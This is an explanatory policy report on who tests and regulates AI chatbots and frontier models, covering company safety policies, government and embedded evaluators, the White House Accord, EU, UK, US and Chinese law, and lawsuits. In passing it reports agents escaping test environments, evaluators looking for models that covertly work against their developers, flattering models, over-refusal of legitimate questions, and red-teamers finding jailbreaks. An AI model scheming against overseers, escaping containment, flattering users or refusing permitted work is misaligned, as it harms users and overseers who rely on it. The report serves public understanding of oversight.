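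Anthropic announced the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and gave three reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished.

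The political climate had also turned against regulation, so a company that reached a threshold could not count on governments to impose the same safeguards on its competitors. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

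If the most careful company pauses and the others continue, the public may get equally dangerous models from developers with weaker guardrails. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, and a promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would bind the company when pausing was expensive. Anthropic says it chose to change the policy before reaching the higher levels, which is more honest than breaking it later but also means the promise was never seriously tested.

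The old policy did have practical effects. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop its classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. A voluntary rule can change what a company builds as long as following it isn't too burdensome.

The new policy replaces hard commitments with public goals, on which Anthropic will grade itself, and Risk Reports every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports. Anthropic appoints the reviewers, gives them a version with few or no redactions, and has them publish a review of its reasoning. Those terms are better than anything SaferAI found in 2025. But when Anthropic announced them, none of its models required a review yet.

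Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as voluntary and as a "living document". It lists five versions issued in under two and a half years. Some revision is unavoidable in a field that moves this fast, but users who rely on a particular promise have no say when the company withdraws it.

### Who tests, and on whose terms

Four voluntary arrangements give outsiders a closer look than an ordinary account would.

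| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | What the tester may see | Publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | The government, if the company agrees to take part | What the company provides under a voluntary agreement | Possible, but the centre has stopped publishing its research | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government, with the company's cooperation for anything not on public sale | Public models, and whatever else companies provide | Publishes findings | None |
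| Evaluators embedded at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected internal models, code, data and monitoring systems | OpenAI promises public reports | None |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each company | Left largely to the company | Auditors report to a committee of the company's board | None |

CAISSI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the new name of the centre whose researchers assessed Fable 5's safeguards in June. The National Law Review reports that CAISSI's voluntary agreements cover national-security risks such as cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and threats to critical infrastructure. Such tests would reveal little about how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager.

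On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of AI models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes. In May his administration had been considering a rule that would require companies to obtain government clearance before releasing certain models. When the government restricted Fable 5 ten days after the order, it used export controls.

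By 3 August the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability, but the official who announced this did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House discussed the rules with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others the next day (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

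Test developers have a good reason to keep their questions secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with CAISSI, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, which then stop being a reliable measure. That doesn't justify hiding the pass mark or the results. Scale's own chemistry test shows that a company can publish results without releasing the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale withheld the data but announced its findings on roughly 30 frontier models. Scale found that when models recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, they still answered it in most cases.

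NIST never published its report on an older study. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites several people familiar with the matter, who told the magazine WIRED in 2025 that officials withheld the finished report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing similar studies had also been very difficult under President Joe Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the account of the motive rests on unnamed sources. Users of those systems gained nothing directly from the study, though company representatives attended the exercise and may have fixed some of the flaws.

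CAISI may now face similar pressure. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre has stopped publishing, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge who is right.

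A government tester can depend on companies' cooperation and still publish unwelcome results. The British institute did so when it reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but it could not order any company to fix the weakness or hold back a model.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four evaluators. They may get more access than GAO's investigators, who could use only the chat window. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what an evaluation needs, they may examine unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

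With this access, an evaluator could find out whether staff raised a concern before a release, or whether a test left out an obvious danger. But the first assignments mainly concern the control of agents. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI has not announced a comparable evaluation of how ChatGPT handles a jailbreak or a user in crisis.

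OpenAI chose the evaluators, and the Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations. An evaluator that wants to be invited back therefore has reason to be careful about what it publishes. Goodfire will publish its discoveries, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The arrangement could still work well if OpenAI publishes the terms, including who may delay or edit a report. An evaluator could then tell the public when the company refuses to show it something.

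### The White House Accord

OpenAI says that these evaluations also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page voluntary document with four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models, sets up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and brings in an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee oversees all three.

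The committee receives the auditors' reports and must make sure the company fixes any problems. This addresses a weakness that SaferAI found in most frameworks, which gave the board little formal role. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Two companies could both announce a clean audit after very different examinations.

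The dangers it lists are cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor who checked only for those would miss the flattery in GPT-4o, Meta's rules on romantic chats with children, and OpenAI's decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

The companies made little visible progress on the Accord in its first two months. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports continuing calls for Congress to make audits compulsory. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the signatories set deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Unless a company finishes its standards early,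 its auditor will start work up to a month before they exist.

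## What oversight does the law already require?

As of 4 December 2026, a company that offers a chatbot in Europe, Britain and California must follow several laws. Some deal with catastrophes such as an AI-assisted weapon, and others with children, crisis conversations or intimate images. Hardly any set a standard for how well a guardrail has to work.

| Law | In force on 4 December 2026? | Whom it covers | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
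|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: duties on general-purpose models | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 | Model developers, with extra duties for the most advanced models | European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: ban on AI-generated intimate images | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Providers, and those who use a system to make such images | AI Office and national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
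| EU Digital Services Act: strictest duties | Yes | Very large platforms and search engines | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes | Services for sharing content, searching or publishing pornography | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Developers of the largest models | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
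| New York RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 243 | Yes | Operators of companion chatbots | Injured people, in court | No cap: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

### Europe's duties on models

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the products built on them. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, but these duties have little to do with guardrails.

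The Act sets stricter requirements for developers whose models may pose *systemic risks*, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a broader set of risks than most company frameworks do, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

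The Act sets no limit on how many jailbreaks may succeed. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a more detailed way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to meet the Act's duties another way. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

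Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It first used these powers later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives Monday 24 August, which seems more likely.

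In an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models. The Act itself requires testing, but its preamble accepts either internal or independent external testing. The firmer expectation of outside evaluators comes from the voluntary code. A company that relied on its own staff might therefore be able to argue that it had complied, and a dispute over this would show how much independent checking Europe can compel.

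On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, about agents that had escaped their test environments. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices and whether newer models are harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. When she spoke, the Commission had only asked questions, though she said it could open investigations.

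Three policy groups and several researchers argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that this arrangement is weak because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on computing power and test results. The Commission can already ask to examine a model, so it probably lacks staff and experience more than legal authority.

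### Europe's rules for the chatbot itself

A July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office stronger powers over finished products. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok apps. It also supervises AI built into very large platforms. If another firm builds a homework helper on OpenAI's API, a national authority generally supervises it instead.

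For the products it supervises, the Office can inspect a company's premises, question staff, order access to the system and appoint independent auditors. It can also order a company to keep its data, which is useful because two companies deleted parts of the chat histories in GAO's tests. If a company resists, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

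These powers are strong, but they enforce only a few rules for an ordinary chatbot. It must tell users they are dealing with AI, and it must not manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might cover a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions or deepens a teenager's despair. But to prove a breach, a regulator would have to show that the system materially distorted the person's behaviour and that this caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That would raise many of the same problems of proof as the suicide lawsuits.

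### The ban on intimate images

The rule that took effect on 2 December 2026 comes closest to a legal performance standard for guardrails. It prohibits offering AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

A system breaks the rule if its purpose is to make such material, as with "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs. It also breaks the rule if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably. The regulation's examples of safeguards include refusal training, classifiers, usage restrictions and ways for people to report abuse. A provider must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, and correct misuse that it observes or that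 others report.

The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it, so a provider cannot defend itself merely by showing that it has a policy or a filter. The regulation does not set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently". The Commission's draft guidelines may make the standard clearer. They are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

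The ban would probably not have covered all the images Grok produced last winter. They were foreseeable and reproducible, but the rule on adults excludes realistic pictures that don't expose intimate parts, and many of the Grok images put women in bikinis. Someone whose photograph was altered in that way would have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection or harassment.

The ban took effect two days ago, so it is too early to know how well it will work. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their services. Pressing the app stores may work faster than pursuing each app's owner, who may be hard to find. People can also complain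 to the authorities or go to court to enforce the rules.

### The investigations over Grok

In January 2026, without waiting for the new ban, the Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a major new feature before they launch it, and to reduce those risks. In principle, this directly addresses limits that a company has set badly, because the regulator can fault the company for not assessing the risks without having to show that anyone defeated a filter.

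On 3 December, more than ten months after the investigation began, Vergnolle (2026) still treated its outcome as open in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it has. The new ban adds coverage of image generators outside large platforms. But X's users made the images within days, and a year-long investigation can only punish what happened or deter future cases.

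Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. It is examining whether X assessed the risk to users, removed illegal images quickly and protected children. Ofcom can impose fines and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block a service.

How far the Act applies to a chatbot depends on what the chatbot does. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Act applies if users can share generated content or their own characters with one another, if the product searches several websites, or if it generates pornography. The Act therefore covers Character.AI and ChatGPT's search function at least in part. It largely does not cover private conversations with a chatbot that does none of these things. In February 2026 Ofcom said that this gap prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, although the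 same model could generate the same images there as on X. That month the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content.

California's attorney general also began investigating xAI in January and sent it a letter demanding that it stop producing the images. X had announced its block on editing pictures of real people two days before the letter, when several regulators were already involved, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the change.

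### State laws on severe risks

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report on the risks they assessed and how far outsiders took part in the assessment. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against staff who report serious dangers.

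In effect, the law turns a company's own promises into legal duties without setting a standard that its framework has to meet. This gives the company a reason to promise less or to word its promises loosely. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The weaknesses SaferAI found in the frameworks could therefore also make SB 53 hard to enforce.

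An earlier draft of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest providers.

SB 53 also defines harm narrowly. A *catastrophic risk* means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must report certain critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that hurts nobody does not count, so none of the companies would have had to report one like GAO's. The attack in Tumbler Ridge, with eight victims, was also well below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

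New York's RAISE Act will apply similar duties from 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at severe risks.

Two California bills, in their 2025 forms, dealt with the people who would check AI companies. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private expert bodies to certify developers that chose to apply, and certification would have given those developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. Registration would make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified auditor who favours it, but would not require the company to hire any auditor.

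### State laws on chatbot users

SB 243, which California passed in the same year as SB 53, deals with much more common harms. It applies to *companion chatbots*, defined as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts customer service bots and video game characters. Character.AI plainly fits the definition. ChatGPT probably does for some of its users, though OpenAI could argue that it sells a general assistant.

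According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), an operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of that protocol. It must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must say that it isn't.

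The law adds protections for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and must take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from them. Because these protections apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, they depend on its age checks and give it some reason not to look too closely at its users' ages.

An operator can have a protocol and still fail a particular person. In the McGill audit, for example, chatbots offered a crisis resource but also produced the harmful content. SB 243 requires a method for preventing this, but does not set an acceptable failure rate or require outside testing. From July 2027, operators must send the state an annual report, which should at least give researchers some figures.

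People harmed by a violation can sue for damages and for a court order to stop it. They do not have to wait for a regulator to act, but they first have to find out what went wrong, and the company holds most of the evidence.

The legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. AB 2023, as it stood in April 2026, proposed requirements that SB 243 lacks: risk assessments, parental controls, limits on excessively sycophantic replies to children, and annual independent audits with confidential reports to the attorney general. Industry groups called the requirements too prescriptive, while one children's advocacy group said they did not go far enough.

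Other states have passed different laws. New York has required since November 2025 that AI companions detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are talking to a machine. Illinois bars companies from offering therapy by AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000. The Illinois law is more relevant than SB 243 to the Character.AI "therapist" that recommended a schedule for coming off an antidepressant.

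### What Washington has done

The United States has no general federal law on chatbot guardrails. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on its older power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. A provider that advertises protection for teenagers but does not deliver it could be deceiving its customers. The National Law Review reports that the FTC already applies consumer law to companies' claims about the safety of their AI. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues that regulators can use these powers and federal rules on children's data without waiting for new legislation.

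In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies must answer, but the order is part of a study and does not accuse them of wrongdoing or require them to change their products. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so its threat of penalties is weaker than the EU's.

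State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws. The California committee cites a letter in which 42 of them told AI developers that sycophantic and delusional answers were "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's ability to make their own choices. The letter doesn't settle the legal question, but if a court agreed, consumer law would apply to a flattering model like the GPT-4o of April 2025.

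The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not regulate the guardrails of the AI models used to make them.

President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order also sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The administration wants a single national framework instead of differing state laws, to help American companies compete with China. Following 50 different sets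 of rules would be hard for a startup, although the largest providers can afford the lawyers.

The order did not cancel any state law. Its critics, including Republican governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, say only Congress can do that, and Congress had twice declined. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review and related steps by the FTC and the communications regulator were unfinished. Trump's adviser David Sacks had said the administration would not target laws on children's online safety, so the order threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act more than SB 243. Even without a successful lawsuit, it could make state legislators more cautious about passing new laws.

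### China's rules on human-like services

China has regulated emotional dependence more directly. Its rules on services that imitate human personality and interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 required a person to take over a conversation when a user mentioned suicide, a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a child could use an emotional companion. It also required large services to undergo a security assessment. Providing a person to take over a conversation is much more demanding for a company than displaying a helpline number. But the same regulator polices political speech, so its access to intimate conversations carries a risk that users in other countries would have good reason to refuse.

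### What the courts have decided

Where no statute applies, people who have been harmed can still sue. The families in the chatbot death cases argue that the chatbot is a defective product. Under American product law, a maker can be liable for a dangerous design even if it was not careless, but the family must prove that the design was defective and that the defect caused the death. One common way to show a defect is to point to a safer design that was practical at the time. Evidence that a rival chatbot handled the same conversations better could help, although a jury would want to know whether the products were comparable.

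The companies have two main replies. They say a chatbot provides a service or expresses ideas, so it is not a product like a car or a ladder. They also say its answers are speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered product liability and free speech arguments in the case that Megan Garcia brought over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Conway allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the Character.AI app, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the app's output was speech, though she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech.

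In this ruling, the judge left open whether AI output is protected, although some accounts say she ruled that it is not. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, before either side had presented its evidence. A trial court's ruling also does not bind other courts, and no appeal court reviewed her reasoning because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

The line between design and ideas will be hard to draw in other cases. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A reply that tells a suicidal teenager nobody else understands him is made of words, but it may result from training that rewarded agreeable answers. Product law will cover most failures in how chatbots talk to vulnerable people if courts treat the training as design, but little beyond age checks, time limits and alerts to parents if they treat the reply as expression.

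*Raine v. OpenAI*, in a California court, involves the same product theory and OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use. British Columbia's lawsuit over Tumbler Ridge concerns whether a company that has learned of a possible attack has any duty to people who never used its product. American courts are usually reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, but they make exceptions, such as for some therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person.

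Settlements compensate families and can push a company to change its product, but they also keep the evidence from the public and leave the legal question without a court ruling. In Europe a new product liability directive may produce clearer rulings. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

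### Which failures fall outside the law

The legal duty to guard against deliberate bypasses depends on the type of harm. Europe requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risk of weapons and major cyber attacks, and providers of image tools to resist foreseeable attempts to make intimate images. If someone gets a chatbot to help plan a more ordinary attack, as GAO's investigators did, they have broken the provider's terms and perhaps the criminal law, but the provider has probably not broken any rule on how strong its guardrails must be.

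A few US states and China have the most specific legal protections for vulnerable users. Elsewhere, protection comes mostly from general rules on manipulation, consumer protection and defective products, which courts and regulators have barely applied to chatbots. Adults in crisis have less protection than children almost everywhere.

The law covers some limits that are too loose. The Digital Services Act could penalise X for launching its image feature without assessing the risk, and SB 243 would now count against a written policy like Meta's if the policy allowed sexually explicit conversations with known minors. Romantic conversations that are not sexually explicit are less clearly covered. None of these laws offers a remedy for the opposite mistake, over-refusal. A toxicologist whose legitimate questions are blocked can complain to the company or buy another product.

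The widest gap concerns warnings about dangerous users. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, and SB 53 and the EU AI Act require reports of certain serious incidents. The new European image ban also requires providers to correct reported misuse. But no general law in Canada or the United States required OpenAI to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life, but it is unsettled whether a private chat with an AI counts as hosted content. In most places, a woman who tells a provider that one of its users is stalking her has no legal right to a decision or even a reply.

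## Should outside bodies oversee consumer AI?

Legislators could close many of these gaps, and some of the largest AI companies now want them to try. People disagree about who should check chatbots' guardrails and who should make the final decision when the provider and the checker differ, but almost nobody argues that chatbots should have no guardrails.

### The companies' calls for rules

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for binding national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing severe risks. He wants common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, but only for the handful of laboratories that build the most capable models. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, one of which would require independent audits of companion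 chatbots that children use. Governor Newsom signed two of the others, SB 813 and AB 1405, the same day (The Standard, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*). These two bills set up a framework for independent evaluators and auditors.

OpenAI has changed its position before. In 2023 it called for regulation in public while lobbying the European Union to weaken its rules, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. By March 2025, the top companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). OpenAI attributes its latest change to a recent jump in its models' abilities. It also followed the Hugging Face breach and came while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Whatever the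 motive, a company that has changed course this often could do so again, which is a reason to put its promises into law while it still supports them.

Anthropic's Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development three days later. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, but President Trump did not. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

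According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, critics close to the White House suspect instead that the companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals. The same rule could not both bankrupt OpenAI, as Trump fears, and protect its dominance, but very strict rules might do the first and mild rules with a lot of paperwork might do the second.

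Congress has not settled the matter. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said in September that legislation can't be rushed. Democrats, who take control next year, plan to set rules, and the Associated Press reports that some Republicans have joined them on bills. Members still disagree about whether a federal law should displace state AI laws (preemption).

### Who pays for a failure?

EPIC wants companies to be liable for chatbots that injure people, as they would be for a charger that starts a fire. It wrote a model bill with two other groups that sets out when a company is liable, and more than 70 organisations have endorsed it. The argument for liability is strongest when the injured person was never a customer. The women whose photographs Grok altered and the families in Tumbler Ridge had no contract with the companies and could not put pressure on them by switching to a competitor.

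Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a similar argument about AI that surpasses human intelligence. He told the Associated Press that building it is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". He is talking about human extinction, which is very different from a bad answer about antidepressants, but in both cases a company takes a risk that may harm other people.

A common reply is that reputation, contracts and lawsuits already make companies careful. Lehane himself makes the commercial case, writing that a technical lead will matter little if people don't trust AI enough to adopt it. Governments can also sue under existing law. In May 2026, for example, Pennsylvania announced a lawsuit against Character.AI over a chatbot allegedly labelled a licensed mental health professional (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*).

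Distrust does not seem to have driven many users away from AI companies so far. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies, yet ChatGPT has kept growing. Lawsuits deter a company only to the extent that it expects to lose them. Suppose a failure would do $100 million of damage, but victims have only a 10 per cent chance of discovering what happened, proving the cause and winning. The company would expect to pay $10 million, so it would save money by not buying a $20 million safeguard that would prevent all the damage.

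Stronger liability would narrow that difference. But a court is an outside body too, so people who rely on lawsuits have already accepted some outside control. They disagree with supporters of regulation mainly about whether that control should come before or after someone is harmed.

### Competition at home and with China

Competition can put a careful company at a disadvantage. If one company holds back a model for a month to improve its crisis responses, users may move to a company that didn't wait. Each company then has a reason to release early, even if all of them would prefer more time. For similar reasons, Amodei wants the leading companies to coordinate their pace. A law that bound them all would let a careful company wait without falling behind.

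Trump objects that new guardrails would benefit China. Chinese officials presented Amodei's proposal as an American attempt to contain their country's AI development, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). Given this mutual suspicion, a company or country that slows down can't count on its rivals to follow.

Amodei was writing about limits on building more capable models, and the objection is serious against such limits. It is much weaker against a requirement to test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. Such a test need not delay research for long, and China already regulates emotional companion chatbots more strictly than the United States does.

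### Can users judge for themselves?

A buyer who can tell that a chatbot writes well still cannot tell how often its guardrails fail. Specialists have much more information than a parent with a free account, but even they find this increasingly difficult. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behavior is getting harder to explain.

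Ambrose, who writes for the technology think tank ITIF, would give parents more control instead of imposing the same restrictions on every family. A feature that is addictive for one child may be valuable for another, and parents can judge this better than legislators can. She recommends time limits, privacy settings and content filters that parents can easily find, along with lessons in judging what a chatbot says.

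This is a good answer to questions about a particular child, such as whether she should be chatting at midnight. It doesn't help a parent find out whether the crisis response works, because that takes hundreds of test conversations. Besides relying on parents and companies, Ambrose wants Congress to require device makers to offer a setting that tells apps a user is a child, and she supports laws that make chatbots refer suicidal users to help.

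### Self-grading and inside knowledge

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, told Vox in 2023 that people had learned from a decade of "tech-enabled crises", and that the evidence clearly showed "self-regulatory approaches don't work". A company that writes its own safety rules can weaken them when they become inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause, and xAI dropped thresholds that one of its models had already exceeded.

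West also noticed that OpenAI's calls for regulation always included a qualifier, such as a capability threshold, that exempted everything it was already selling. That criticism only partly fits OpenAI's position in 2026. The federal rules it wants would cover its current flagship model, and it has endorsed a bill on children's chatbots. But its federal proposal is still about frontier risks, so it would do little about chatbots that flatter users or a company that misses a stalking victim's warning.

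Supporters of self-regulation reply that the provider knows its system best and can fix it fastest. Trump encourages "self-policing", and Ambrose wants companies to build shared standards from measures such as OpenAI's age prediction. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within days of the first complaints, faster than any agency could have. Rules also go out of date quickly. A law requiring the best classifier of early 2025 would have mandated a design that Anthropic has since replaced with a cheaper and probably stronger one.

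A company's inside knowledge is a good reason to let it design fixes for its AI, but not to let it alone decide whether fixes are needed. An outside inspector can find a fault without knowing how to fix it. Companies also don't always act quickly, as OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account showed.

Lehane proposes basing rules on what a model can do and revising them as the technology changes, so that they don't become outdated. This helps, but a rule general enough to last leaves companies less sure what it requires.

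### Vague duties and free speech

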